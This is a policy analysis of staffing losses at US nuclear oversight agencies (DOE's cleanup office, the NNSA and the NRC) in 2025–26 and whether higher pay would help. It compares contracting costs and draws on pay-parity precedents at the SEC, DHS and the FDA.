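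Salary and benefits for a nuclear engineer at a research firm come to about $193,000, based on estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Congressional Budget Office. Overhead varies among laboratories, so the table uses two illustrative rates, 50 and 100 percent of pay and benefits. It also assumes that the agency needs one federal employee to specify and check the work for every five laboratory experts.

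| Cost of one expert for a year | In-house | Laboratory, 50% overhead | Laboratory, 100% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and overhead | $290,000 | $290,000 | $386,000 |
| Share of a federal monitor | None | $58,000 | $58,000 |
| Total | $290,000 | $348,000 | $444,000 |

On these assumptions, a laboratory expert costs between 20 and 53 percent more than an in-house one. The in-house figure is an average for all staff, and a senior engineer in Washington could cost more, which would narrow the difference. Laboratory prices may also include equipment that an agency would have to buy separately.

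A contracted laboratory can be cheaper if the agency needs the expert for only part of the year. A seismic specialist who reviews a reactor site for three months would cost $111,000 at the higher laboratory rate, against $290,000 for a permanent employee with little to do for the other nine months. The laboratory is cheaper for up to about eight months of work a year at the higher rate, and for up to ten at the lower rate.

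For permanent work, however, a federal pay ceiling can cost the government money. An agency that cannot hire an expert at the ceiling might buy similar expertise from a laboratory for up to $154,000 a year more than an average employee costs. If it could have hired the expert directly for another $50,000, the ceiling would not have saved money.

### An agency must be able to judge the work

The main objection to contracting is that an agency short of experts cannot buy expertise well. It has to choose the right question, pick a laboratory that can answer it, and recognize a weak answer. If nobody at the agency understands fuel behavior, a report that omits an important way fuel can fail may look complete. The laboratory also has an interest in finding that it needs to do more research. An agency can hire a second laboratory to review the first, but that costs more and still leaves the agency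 to settle any disagreement.

The energy department provides the best evidence on this objection because contractors do most of its nuclear work. Its federal staff write the requirements, inspect the sites and judge the contractors' performance. Two 2026 reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describe what happened when many of those staff left.

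### The cleanup office

The department's Office of Environmental Management oversees the cleanup of contaminated nuclear weapons sites. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that its staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025. The office had said in 2023 that it needed 1,515, and by September 2025, 45 percent of its positions were vacant. The shortage was worse in nuclear engineering, where 19 positions were filled and 23 were vacant.

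Government Executive's *Nuclear waste oversight at risk as staffing vacancies mount, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 44 percent of posts were vacant for facility representatives, who work at the sites and check that contractors follow safety rules. Los Alamos had one representative left. The Carlsbad office in New Mexico, which oversees an underground repository for radioactive waste from the weapons program, had none, and NOTUS, a news site, reports that a related post of facility director was also empty.

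At Hanford in Washington State, the government spends nearly $3 billion a year on cleanup, mostly through contractors. Cary reports in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* that federal staff there fell from 305 to 209 in one year, which is a 31 percent drop rather than the headline's 37 percent. Each remaining employee oversees about $14 million of spending a year, up from about $10 million. To keep work going, the department hired support contractors and moved some tasks to the site contractors. This is the clearest example of the objection, because the site contractors took over some of the work of the federal staff who oversee them.

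It is harder to show that safety has suffered. Officials told GAO that vacancies had not yet stopped any work, though they worried that exhausted employees could make operations less safe. The department told Government Executive that the office remains "fully equipped" with the expertise it needs. In July 2024, when the vacancy rate was 17 percent, GAO linked understaffing to delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. A much higher rate is good reason to expect more of these problems, but GAO has not attributed any particular accident to the 2025 departures.

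The vacancy rate could fall without any improvement in oversight. The office is proposing a staff of 950, according to the American Nuclear Society (2026). If the total were 950 posts instead of 1,515, only about 10 percent would be vacant with the present 856 employees. Officials told GAO in March 2026 that they did not plan to reduce the cleanup work to match a smaller workforce.

### The nuclear weapons agency

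Federal staff at the NNSA fell from 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 to 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report *National Nuclear Security Administration*. They oversee about 70,000 contractor personnel and an annual budget of $25 billion, during the agency's heaviest workload since the Cold War. If the number of contractor personnel stayed the same, the number per federal employee rose from about 35 to 40.

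The agency cut back some of its oversight of nuclear materials security, which covers the protection of weapons-usable material from theft or misuse. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog's summary of GAO's full findings, one field office that GAO did not name lost about 40 percent of the security staff who do this work, and the agency's environment, safety and health office shrank from 79 people to 60. Newhouse (2026) also reported the cutback in a trade press article, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*.

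NNSA officials said they would use technology, including AI, to work more efficiently, but they told GAO that limited staff expertise and restrictions on classified work constrain their use of AI. New tools may help a competent overseer read documents faster, but the agency still needs someone who can tell whether the output is right.

The agency had too few overseers even before 2025. A 2020 internal review found that its program offices lacked the resources to oversee contractors effectively on two weapon modernization programs, as Government Executive (2024) reported. A staffing study the same year estimated that the agency needed 2,369 full-time employees, according to GAO. Even the 1,992 requested for 2027 would be 16 percent below that.

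### Separating pay from staff reductions

The cleanup office lost 409 people in 2025, 312 of them through the deferred resignation program, which let federal employees stop work on paid leave before they resigned or retired. Some probationary employees at Hanford were dismissed, and a federal hiring freeze made it harder to replace those who left. The federal pay scale hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so it cannot explain why the office lost a third of its staff.

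The NNSA is an even clearer case because it was growing until early 2025. Bureaucracy Times reports that it had a net gain of 129 federal employees in the years before the decline, under the same pay rules. The agency hired 95 people in one quarter of fiscal 2024 and two in the same quarter a year later. In the four quarters from January 2025, it hired 35 people while 256 left. Its funding for salaries and expenses rose from $475 million to $525 million during the period GAO studied, so a lack of funds does not seem to explain the decline either.

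Of those 256 people, 112 took the deferred resignation offer. The other 144 left at an average of 36 a quarter, compared with about 41 to 46 departures a quarter in the agency's other quarters since fiscal 2023. So there was no wave of ordinary resignations for better pay, though some of the people who took the offer would probably have left anyway.

Pay probably had more to do with the shortages that came before the cuts. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that the agency struggled to recruit and keep staff partly because other agencies and private firms wanted the same skills. The agency had offered incentive payments but had not regularly measured whether they worked. Workload also contributed, and some officials blamed it for the departure of scientists and engineers. The cleanup office had 263 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2023, before the reductions. That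 is a rough upper limit on the number pay could explain, since some of those posts must have been empty for other reasons.

Pay may also have influenced who accepted the government's offer to leave. An engineer with a good private job waiting had more reason to take several months of paid leave than one without. Higher salaries might have kept some of these people, but the agencies were hiring too few people to replace those who would still have left.

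Contracts gave the laboratories' workers more protection from the civil service cuts than the officials who oversee them had. The protection was incomplete. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, also reviewed about 1,400 support contractors who work alongside NNSA staff, according to Semafor's *DOGE reviews nuclear contractors*. But a government can cut its own payroll in months and still have to pay for most of the contracted work, which leaves it with fewer people to judge what it is buying.

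Rebuilding that ability takes much longer than hiring. The cleanup office planned to add about 174 people in fiscal 2026, some of them from elsewhere in the department, and officials expected many to need at least a year of training. An employee at Hanford can still count as new after two to five years. Federal project directors there can need up to ten years to qualify for certain projects.

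## Does pay explain why nuclear regulators lose experienced staff?

The Energy Department's nuclear offices shrank in 2025 mostly because the government encouraged staff to leave and stopped replacing them. Pay is a more plausible cause at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Reactor companies want the people it trains, nearly everyone who left did so by choice, and Congress had given the agency powers to pay more only six months before the losses began. The NRC hardly used those powers, which could have helped if low pay drove the departures.

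### How many people left

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, is the main study of the losses. The auditors tracked NRC staffing from July 2024 to June 2026, interviewed agency officials and outside stakeholders, and found a net loss of about 500 staff, mostly through voluntary retirement.

Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece arguing that the losses did little harm, gives more detailed figures from GAO's full report. Staff numbers fell 16 percent, from 2,957 to 2,477. About 740 people left and 270 joined. Nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, and the NRC dismissed only four people.

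The NRC was growing before 2025, from 2,686 staff in January 2022 to 2,885 on January 19, 2025, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*, a set of answers to senators from August 2025. These figures leave out the inspector general's office, so they may not match GAO's count exactly. The NRC's pay scale was much the same while it was growing as when it began to shrink.

The table shows attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year. The figures come from slides the Nuclear Regulatory Commission presented in June 2025, except the final 2025 rate, which Freedom Bunker attributes to GAO.

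| Fiscal year | Departures | Attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 218 | 6.8% |
| 2018 | 178 | 5.9% |
| 2019 | 199 | 6.9% |
| 2020 | 188 | 6.8% |
| 2021 | 181 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 251 | 9.4% |
| 2023 | 199 | 7.4% |
| 2024 | 210 | 7.6% |
| 2025 | 291 (projected in June) | 12.4% |

The US job market was unusually strong in 2022, so outside offers may explain that year's jump in attrition. But attrition fell back a year later without any special raise for NRC staff.

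Shortly before the big losses, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) drew on staff surveys, including one of departing employees, and concluded that the NRC was retaining its staff effectively. It put normal federal attrition at 7 to 9 percent. In fiscal 2023, the only NRC occupations that lost more than 10 percent of their staff were administrative assistants and health physicists (specialists in radiation protection). Nuclear engineers lost a smaller share. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had described difficulty in both hiring and retaining the staff needed to license advanced reactors. The two findings are compatible if the shortage was concentrated in a few specialties, or if the main difficulty was in hiring.

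### How an agency grows old

A regulator that hired the same number of people every year would lose about the same number to retirement every year, but the NRC has hired in bursts. In 2007 it expected at least 20 applications for 29 new reactors, and by 2010 it had about 4,000 staff, according to Freedom Bunker. Most of the applications came to nothing, and the agency then hired few people for many years under tight budgets.

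Dividing departures by the attrition rate suggests that the NRC's workforce fell from roughly 3,200 in fiscal 2017 to 2,700 in fiscal 2021. About 760 people left between the middle of the first year and the middle of the last, so the agency probably hired only about 260, or one for every three who left. It shrank by about 500 people even though attrition stayed below 7 percent. It probably also has too few mid-career staff to take over from those who joined in the 2000s.

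Federal employees can normally draw a full pension at 62 with five years of service, at 60 with 20 years, or at 55 to 57, depending on birth year, with 30 years. An engineer who left a power company at 40 to join the NRC in 2006 therefore became eligible in 2026. By December 2024, a third of the NRC's staff, about 960 people, could already retire. The Energy Department's cleanup office expects a similar share, 35 percent of its present staff, to be eligible by the end of 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society.

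Most people who can retire don't do so immediately. Even if all 199 people who left in fiscal 2023 had retired, they would have been fewer than a quarter of those eligible. So age explains why the agency was vulnerable to a wave of retirements but not why the wave came in 2025.

Replacements take a long time to train. NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting in May, describes the main program for graduates in science and engineering. Apprentices spend three months on technical and regulatory basics, then five months in each of three jobs. In the first three groups, which started in 2020, 2022 and 2024, 71 people completed the program. The NRC expected 30 apprentices to start in July 2026, and they should finish around the beginning of 2028. If one of them replaces an inspector who retired in April 2025, the post will have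 gone nearly three years without a trained successor, and the new inspector will still have far less experience.

### The hiring freeze and the offers to leave

The federal hiring freeze of January 2025 and the deferred resignation program also applied to the NRC. Between January 1, 2025 and April 19, 2026, the NRC lost 510 permanent employees and hired 59. Of those who left, 67 percent retired and most of the others resigned. The 510 include 112 who took the deferred resignation offer.

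The table compares these 16 months with what would have happened if departures had continued at the fiscal 2024 rate and hiring at the fiscal 2023 rate.

| January 2025 to April 2026 | At the earlier rates | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 280 | 510 | 230 more |
| Hires | 375 | 59 | 316 fewer |
| Net change in staff | +95 | −451 | 546 fewer |

On this estimate, the fall in hiring accounts for nearly 60 percent of the change and extra departures for the rest. The earlier hiring figure may include some temporary staff, and the NRC was trying harder than usual to recruit in 2023. If it had needed only to replace people leaving at the old rate, the shortfall in hiring would have been about 220, almost equal to the number of extra departures. Either way, at least half of the decline has nothing to do with people leaving for better pay.

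The hiring freeze allowed exemptions for public safety jobs, according to GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes*, and the NRC used them for some critical posts. But beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, a blog summary of GAO data, reports that 22 major agencies lost nearly 378,000 employees in 2025 and hired about 127,000, or one for every three, while the NRC hired only about one for every nine. The Office of Personnel Management lifted the freeze for the NRC in January 2026, and by spring the agency was hiring more people than it lost.

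Deferred resignation explains up to half of the 230 extra departures, and less if some of the 112 people who took it would have left anyway. It accounted for 76 percent of departures at the Energy Department's cleanup office in 2025, compared with 22 percent at the NRC over a slightly longer period. Even excluding those resignations, the NRC lost people faster than usual. Another 184 employees left from January 20 to the end of July 2025, about 29 a month compared with 17 or 18 in fiscal 2024.

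The offer did take many of the people the agency would find hardest to replace. The NRC opened it to all employees, including those in critical posts, and gave senators a list of the 112 jobs that would fall vacant. Judging by title, 66 were held by managers or senior specialists, including seven senior resident inspectors and the general counsel.

### Reorganization

In May 2025 the President ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, reorganize, and reduce its staff, though he accepted that some functions, such as licensing new reactors, might need to grow (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, 2025). The new structure was due to take effect on June 15, 2026, so for more than a year staff did not know exactly where they would work or what they would be doing.

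The NRC also required staff to return to the office, cut its performance scale from five levels to three, and trained supervisors to stop giving inflated ratings. A 61-year-old engineer who could retire on a full pension might reasonably decide to leave rather than accept these changes. Some staff may also have objected to the agency's direction. *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN article (Nilsen, 2026), reports concern among experts that the President's orders were undermining the NRC's independence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) lists pay, a sense of purpose and meaningful career paths as the things that keep NRC staff, and the last two were in doubt in 2025.

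Nobody has published a survey of why people left during this period, so the effects of the reorganization are hard to separate from those of age or outside offers. The timing is consistent with the reorganization causing departures, but reactor companies were also recruiting more actively.

### How much industry offers explain

NRC officials and most of the stakeholders GAO interviewed thought competition from industry had affected the workforce more in recent years. There is good reason to believe them, because the inspector general expected three closed nuclear plants to seek to return to operation, and those plants need experienced engineers and operators at the same time as new reactor developers do. Jennifer Golder, the NRC's chief human capital officer, also told commissioners that a wave of senior leaders had retired or left for industry, but she did not say how many went to industry.

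About 340 of the 510 permanent departures were retirements, and a few of the rest were transfers to other agencies. Even if everyone who resigned had left for a better-paid job, pay would explain at most a third of the departures, unless some of the retirees also went to work in industry.

Some departures that the NRC recorded as retirements were probably motivated partly by pay. A 60-year-old engineer at the top of grade 14 in Washington earns $187,093 a year. With 30 years of service, the engineer would also qualify for a basic federal pension of about $55,000 a year, but could not draw it while staying in the job. At a power company that pays the national median of $134,250, the engineer would receive about $189,000 in salary and pension together, slightly more than the NRC salary. At a company that matches the federal salary, the total would be about $242,000.

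For these staff, the pension makes the gap much larger than the difference in salaries, and the NRC's special pay authority could close only part of it. The authority allows salaries up to $209,600, which is $22,500 more than the engineer already earns. That raise might persuade someone who enjoys the work to stay for two more years, especially since it would also increase their pension, but it would not match an industry job at the same salary. The raise would be a much stronger offer for engineers in their thirties and forties, who cannot yet draw a pension, but they were a minority of those who left.

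Pay probably explains some of the resignations and retirements, perhaps a large share of the retirements among senior specialists. It cannot explain the collapse in hiring in 2025 or the sharp rise in departures in the same months as the offers to leave. I expect that well under half of those who left did so mainly for money, but the NRC has not published the data needed to confirm this.

### Slow hiring and declined offers

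Pay may have a greater effect on who joins the NRC than on who leaves. In fiscal 2023 the agency wanted to hire 400 people and hired 281. It ended the year with 2,722 staff, though its budget covered about 2,880.

The NRC was also slow to hire. The inspector general found that it took an average of 148 days from identifying a vacancy to the new employee's first day, compared with 101 days for the rest of the government and a federal target of 80. The NRC ranked 23rd of 24 mid-sized agencies. The auditors blamed a cumbersome process and too few support staff in human resources, and warned that applicants might accept other offers while they waited. A power company that decides faster can win a candidate without offering higher pay.

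The NRC's records are too incomplete to show whether candidates turned it down over salary. The agency listed 161 people who declined offers in fiscal 2023, but recorded no useful reason for half of them. Staff can select salary as a standard reason, but the auditors did not report how often they chose it. If each entry was a separate outside offer, more than a third of the people who received offers declined them. Knowing why would help the agency decide whether to spend money on salaries or on a faster hiring process.

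By May 2026 the NRC reported an average hiring time of 53 days. It had automated some of the screening, removed duplicate steps, and clarified who was responsible for each stage. The improvement is probably real, but this figure and the earlier one are not directly comparable. The earlier records included a hiring time for only about 65 percent of outside hires, and the agency hired so few people during the freeze that each application would have received more attention. A better test will come when the agency again tries to hire several hundred people in a year.

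### What the NRC did with its new powers

According to GAO, the NRC paid 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses in the two years after the ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024, and did not use its new appointment or pay-setting powers. The bonuses went to fewer than 1% of employees and averaged about $18,600, compared with a legal maximum of $25,000. About 740 people left the agency in the same two years.

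The NRC had appeared to tell Congress something different. In August 2025, senators asked how it had used the Act's hiring and pay powers, and it answered that it had made 27 hires "using direct hire authorities" since October 2024, without saying which authorities. It most likely counted genuine hires made under the direct-hire procedure it already had before the Act. The job notices it sent to the senators support this, because they include direct-hire notices for inspectors, project engineers and project managers, all at grades 11 to 13, and appointments under the ADVANCE Act fall outside the grade system.

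Officials gave GAO several reasons for not using the powers, including the recent reorganization. They also wanted to finish evaluating the workforce first, using a new planning tool that would identify critical shortages. The NRC has postponed the tool several times and now plans to finish it by the end of December 2026. Evaluating the workforce first makes some sense, because managers who don't know which skills are scarce may give special pay to the wrong people. Golder told commissioners that two years earlier the agency could not have identified everyone across its offices who had completed a given technical qualification.

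But the reasons do not explain the whole period. The NRC had the powers for six months before the hiring freeze began. The freeze made it harder to appoint new people, but the agency could still raise the pay of existing staff, and senior engineers were leaving during the freeze. Managers can see without a planning tool that a site is about to lose its senior resident inspector.

The President's order to reduce staff may be a better explanation. The NRC told senators in August 2025 that it planned no layoffs and would use "natural attrition" and internal moves to reshape the organization. An agency that depends on people leaving has little reason to pay them to stay. It would also have been awkward to give some engineers large raises while encouraging their colleagues to take the resignation offer. Still, the NRC could have used its pay powers to keep the people it chose while shrinking overall.

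Since fiscal 2025, the NRC has paid the same ordinary performance award for the same grade and rating in every office. Before that, each office ran its own award budget, so two employees with the same grade and rating could receive different amounts. The new system is fairer, but an office can no longer use these awards to give a little more to a fuel specialist with an outside offer. The main way to do that now is through the ADVANCE Act powers, which the agency has not used.

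Because the NRC barely used the powers, its experience provides almost no evidence on whether higher pay keeps nuclear experts. That may not change, because by July 2026 the agency had a plan for using the powers but no measure of whether they worked. GAO had already criticized it in 2023 for failing to evaluate its earlier recruitment and retention incentives. The agency could start by comparing two-year retention among specialists who received a raise with retention among similar specialists who did not.

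### Fewer people and faster reviews

Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the agency's workforce was his main concern and that its staff losses were unsustainable. He said the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

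The NRC's records support the first part of this. Two-thirds of the permanent staff who left had retired, and Golder said many had long service and deep knowledge. She described a "knowledge vacuum" after senior leaders left, which put great pressure on those who remained. The second part is somewhat exaggerated. In late April 2026 the agency had 56 permanent recruits waiting to start, about 30 of them apprentices. The rest included some returning employees, and the NRC was also advertising for experienced engineers. Federal policy does favor younger recruits, since the Office of Personnel Management wants 30 percent of outside hires to be early in their careers.

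Defenders of the smaller agency reply that it now works faster. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months. That was four months ahead of schedule, and the estimate had been 36 months when the agency expected to have more staff. Freedom Bunker contrasts this with the license for two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which took nearly four years when the NRC had many more people. Douglas Weaver, the newest commissioner, told senators that staff were "fundamentally changing the way we do licensing", not simply doing the old work faster with fewer people (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the NRC's deputy chief AI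 officer also credits AI tools.

The reviews are faster, but the comparisons are weaker than they look. The Vogtle license covered construction and operation, while the BWRX-300 permit covers only construction, so the owner still needs a license to run the reactor. The NRC also changed its target times in May 2025 to match the President's order. Finishing ahead of the new schedule shows that the agency can work quickly on a project that it and the White House consider important, but not whether the reviewers found everything they would have found with more time or more experienced colleagues.

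Part of the saving also comes from doing less work. In 2025 the NRC told senators that it had dropped several low-priority tasks after staff took the resignation offer. An internal proposal that CNN saw would cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, but would not affect the resident inspectors at each plant. If the NRC adopts the cut, it will need fewer inspectors, and its shortage will look smaller without any new hires. Whether the cut makes sensible use of scarce experts depends on what the dropped inspections used to find. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had caught significant problems the plants had missed.

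The savings expected from new methods are also smaller than the staff losses. NRC officials told GAO that the methods could reduce the agency's needs by about 300 full-time posts, compared with a net loss of 480 people. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, gave senators lower figures for the 2027 budget, with 30 posts saved in licensing, 40 in oversight and some in support functions. The same budget proposes to cut 196 posts in total. Most of the officials and stakeholders GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or review delays, but GAO thought it too soon to judge whether the new methods had made up for the lost staff.

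Crowell said the agency has met its recent deadlines partly because it has been reviewing roughly one application at a time, and he doubts that it can do the same in 2027 with several designs at once. He also questioned whether it has the right knowledge for some of the advanced reactors. A team that has lost its only specialist in a particular coolant can borrow one while the agency is handling a single application, but not when three other teams need the same person.

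## Have higher pay scales helped other government agencies to recruit?

The NRC has hardly used its pay powers, so evidence on whether higher public pay works has to come from other US agencies. Congress has let several of them pay more than the General Schedule allows. The best documented case is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets and competes with law firms, accountants and banks for staff.

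### The SEC's pay gap

Congress freed the banking regulators from the federal pay ceilings during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American mortgage lenders failed. The SEC stayed on the General Schedule. According to the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*, a plan it sent to Congress in 2002, banking regulators were paying up to 40 percent more for similar work. A second-year lawyer at the SEC could earn at most $72,000, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, could pay a comparable lawyer $97,800. Private firms were offering senior SEC lawyers $185,000 to $250,000.

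The SEC had lost more than 1,300 people, over 40 percent of its staff, in four years, and it blamed pay. It had an incentive to do so because it wanted money from Congress, but in GAO's 2001 survey, current and former lawyers, accountants and examiners also overwhelmingly named pay as their main reason for leaving. Turnover at the banking regulators, which paid more, was at or slightly below the federal average. This suggests that higher salaries helped, although bank examiners may get fewer private offers than securities lawyers.

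The SEC had already tried smaller pay increases. In 1992 it got permission to pay experienced lawyers and accountants about 10 percent extra. Turnover fell for a while, but staff on these special rates could not receive the locality raises that began in 1994, so their pay advantage gradually disappeared. The SEC also paid retention allowances of 5 to 20 percent to selected staff, and 20 recipients left over three fiscal years. A special rate for economists did better, and the SEC had a net gain of eight economists after it took effect in 2000.

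### Turnover before and after parity

In January 2002 Congress let the SEC set its own pay at levels comparable to the banking regulators'. The SEC estimated the cost at $76 million a year, but the administration left the money out of its next budget request. The SEC started the new scale in May 2002 with $24.8 million in unspent funds, and Congress provided funding for it the following year. The SEC planned to raise salaries by at least 8 percent in Washington and 11 percent in New York, and by more for experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners.

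The table's figures up to 2001 come from the SEC's plan. The 2004 and 2005 figures come from *A Few Highlights of the SEC's 2005 Annual Report* (2005), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, and may not cover exactly the same staff.

| Fiscal year | SEC turnover | Turnover across government | SEC pay arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 9.6% | 7.8% | Special rates, starting to lose value |
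| 1997 | 11.9% | 7.6% | Special rates, mostly eroded |
| 2000 | 13.8% | 6.8% | Special rates, mostly eroded |
| 2001 | 8.5% | 6.4% | New special rates from March |
| 2004 | 6.3% | Not given | Own pay scale |
| 2005 | 7.5% | Not given | Own pay scale |

Turnover at the SEC fell by more than half between 2000 and 2004, but about 70 percent of the drop came in fiscal 2001, before Congress passed the parity law. The agency partly credited that year's drop to its new special pay rates, which were a smaller raise than parity. The technology boom had also ended and the economy was in recession, so private firms were probably making fewer offers. The further drop after 2001 is consistent with parity helping, but much of the earlier improvement might have happened anyway.

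Higher pay was an expensive way to stop people leaving the SEC, even if it caused the whole fall in turnover. Turnover averaged about 11.8 percent from 1994 to 2000 and 6.9 percent in 2004 and 2005. For an agency of 3,000 people, that is roughly 150 fewer departures a year, at a cost of about $500,000 each. The SEC estimated that a new employee was at most 50 percent productive by the end of the first year and 80 percent by the end of the second, so each departure lost it perhaps a year's work. Retention alone would not justify the expense, so the case for pay parity also depends on whether it brought in better people and helped fill empty posts.

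### Vacancies after parity

The SEC filled 328 of 782 vacancies between September 2003 and March 2004, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004). Regional and district offices filled 210 of 294, but the division that reviews companies' financial disclosures filled only 56 of 193. Several divisions still had great difficulty hiring accountants.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress increased the SEC's budget by 45 percent, and the agency created 842 new posts. The scandals also led to stricter disclosure rules, so companies needed more accountants too, as did a new body that oversees auditors. In July 2003 Congress also let the SEC skip competitive hiring for accountants, economists and examiners. SEC officials said the new pay scale helped them recruit and keep staff, but the figures cannot separate its effect from those of the faster hiring,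 the larger budget and the growth in private demand.

The clearest change was in how staff felt about their pay. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) compared answers from 388 lawyers, accountants and examiners with GAO's 2001 results. Staff were significantly more satisfied with their pay, but less satisfied with their immediate supervisors, communication from management, and the performance appraisal system. The survey excluded anyone hired in the previous three years, so it doesn't show whether the new scale appealed to recruits. It also didn't include people who had left in frustration.

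Pay parity raised the ceiling on SEC salaries, but within four years pay compression was back. GAO's *Financial Regulators* found that by 2006 the average base salary of SEC lawyers, $124,379, was 98 percent of the maximum for those below executive level. Arguments about fairness also continued. The SEC's inspector general reviewed a complaint about the agency's pay-setting system, including a program called Pay Transition (SEC 2016).

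### Where the staff went

The SEC argued for higher salaries by pointing to the pay gap with other financial regulators, but few employees moved between these agencies. GAO counted 15,627 employees who left nine financial regulators voluntarily between 1990 and 2006, excluding retirements, and 86 percent of them left federal employment. Of the 1,362 who left in 1997, when the SEC was still on the General Schedule, only 16 moved to another financial regulator.

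The SEC competed for lawyers mainly with private industry, whose pay it never tried to match. An SEC lawyer on the average base salary in 2006 earned about $146,000 in Washington with locality pay, well below the $185,000 to $250,000 that private employers had offered senior lawyers several years earlier. If parity did reduce turnover, it did so by narrowing the gap with private pay.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, also raised base pay in 2003, by 20 percent, to close most of a 25 percent gap with the banking regulators. GAO found that attrition across the financial regulators generally fell from 1990 to 2006. That trend is weak evidence of what any one raise achieved, because some regulators had set their own pay since 1989 and others only since 2002, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation paid some staff to leave as it shrank.

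The SEC also lost staff in 2025 despite its higher pay. GAO reported in 2026 that the agency was meeting to identify skills gaps after the departures and had submitted a new staffing plan in December 2025. As at the NRC, higher pay has a limited effect on staffing when the government wants fewer employees.

### Pay, effort and moves to industry

Economists have studied how pay affects regulators' work more closely than how it affects recruitment. Kalmenovitz (2020) collected the salary, grade and court filing records of every SEC enforcement lawyer from 2002 to 2017. Lawyers who brought enforcement cases were promoted faster, so the raise that came with promotion effectively rewarded bringing cases. According to *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, a summary of the research by Drexel's LeBow business school, lawyers who stood to gain a larger raise did more enforcement work.

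Pay compression shrinks the raise that comes with promotion, so it may also reduce effort. But a count of enforcement cases measures effort better than it measures quality, and a nuclear regulator would not want inspectors to raise trivial violations to get promoted.

Performance pay can also make staff easier to poach. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz compared regulators who came under performance-pay reforms with similar regulators who did not. Those who stayed in government were 62 to 68 percent more likely than average to contribute to a new regulation. But the reforms also increased turnover, and those who left started their first private job on salaries 53 percent higher than those of comparable leavers. A likely explanation is that performance pay encourages people to produce work that private employers notice.

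The finding applies more directly to bonuses than to a higher pay scale for everyone. The closest equivalent at the NRC is the ADVANCE Act's $25,000 performance bonuses. An engineer who wins one for a novel licensing review also shows reactor developers that he or she is worth hiring. A permanent raise would give the engineer a stronger reason to stay than a bonus does.

### Homeland Security's cybersecurity staff

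The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had much more freedom to set pay than the SEC but made less use of it. In 2014 Congress authorized a separate personnel system for the department's cybersecurity staff, who could earn far more at technology companies. The department did not launch the Cybersecurity Talent Management System until November 2021. Its rules allowed salaries up to the Vice President's, then $255,800, and more in rare cases. The General Schedule ceiling that year was $172,500, so the department could offer its best recruits 48 percent more.

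The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to make 150 offers in the first fiscal year of its Cyber Talent Management System. Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022), which drew on internal documents, found that DHS had hired four people through the program with a month of that year left. Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) and Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024) give later counts.

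| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4 hired |
| End of fiscal 2022 | 21 hired |
| April 2023 | About 80 hired |
| June 2024 | 345 offers made, 189 people employed |

Over a similar period, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that protects civilian networks, hired 516 people in one year, far more of them by ordinary routes than through the new system. Jen Easterly, its director, said the new system had brought in "extraordinary talent", so it may have attracted a few people whom the ordinary pay scale would not have.

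Low pay does not seem to have caused the slow start. By June 2024 at least 55 percent of the people who received offers were working for the department, and some of the others may still have been going through clearance or may have joined and left. The department had made only about 11 offers a month since the launch. It had replaced its methods of classifying jobs, assessing applicants and setting pay all at once, and managers had to learn the new system while hiring.

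The department's inspector general later found that the system had brought in only several hundred experts, when its original goal was to help recruit thousands (FEDagent, *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*). The auditors blamed inconsistent hiring practices across the department, complex clearance requirements, and pay that was still below private-sector levels. A higher salary limit cannot solve most of these problems.

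Poor planning in general does not adequately explain this. In 2025 GAO checked how five departments planned their cybersecurity workforces. Homeland Security did best, fully meeting 14 of 15 recommended practices. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, fully met three and did not meet nine. The review covered cybersecurity staff rather than AI researchers, but it suggests that Commerce would have more groundwork to do than Homeland Security did.

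### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines and medical devices, needs some of the same specialists as the companies that make them. It told Congress that it had trouble matching private salaries and benefits for scarce skills such as biostatistics, genetics and biomedical engineering, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 let the FDA hire scientific, technical and professional staff faster and pay them up to the President's salary of $400,000.

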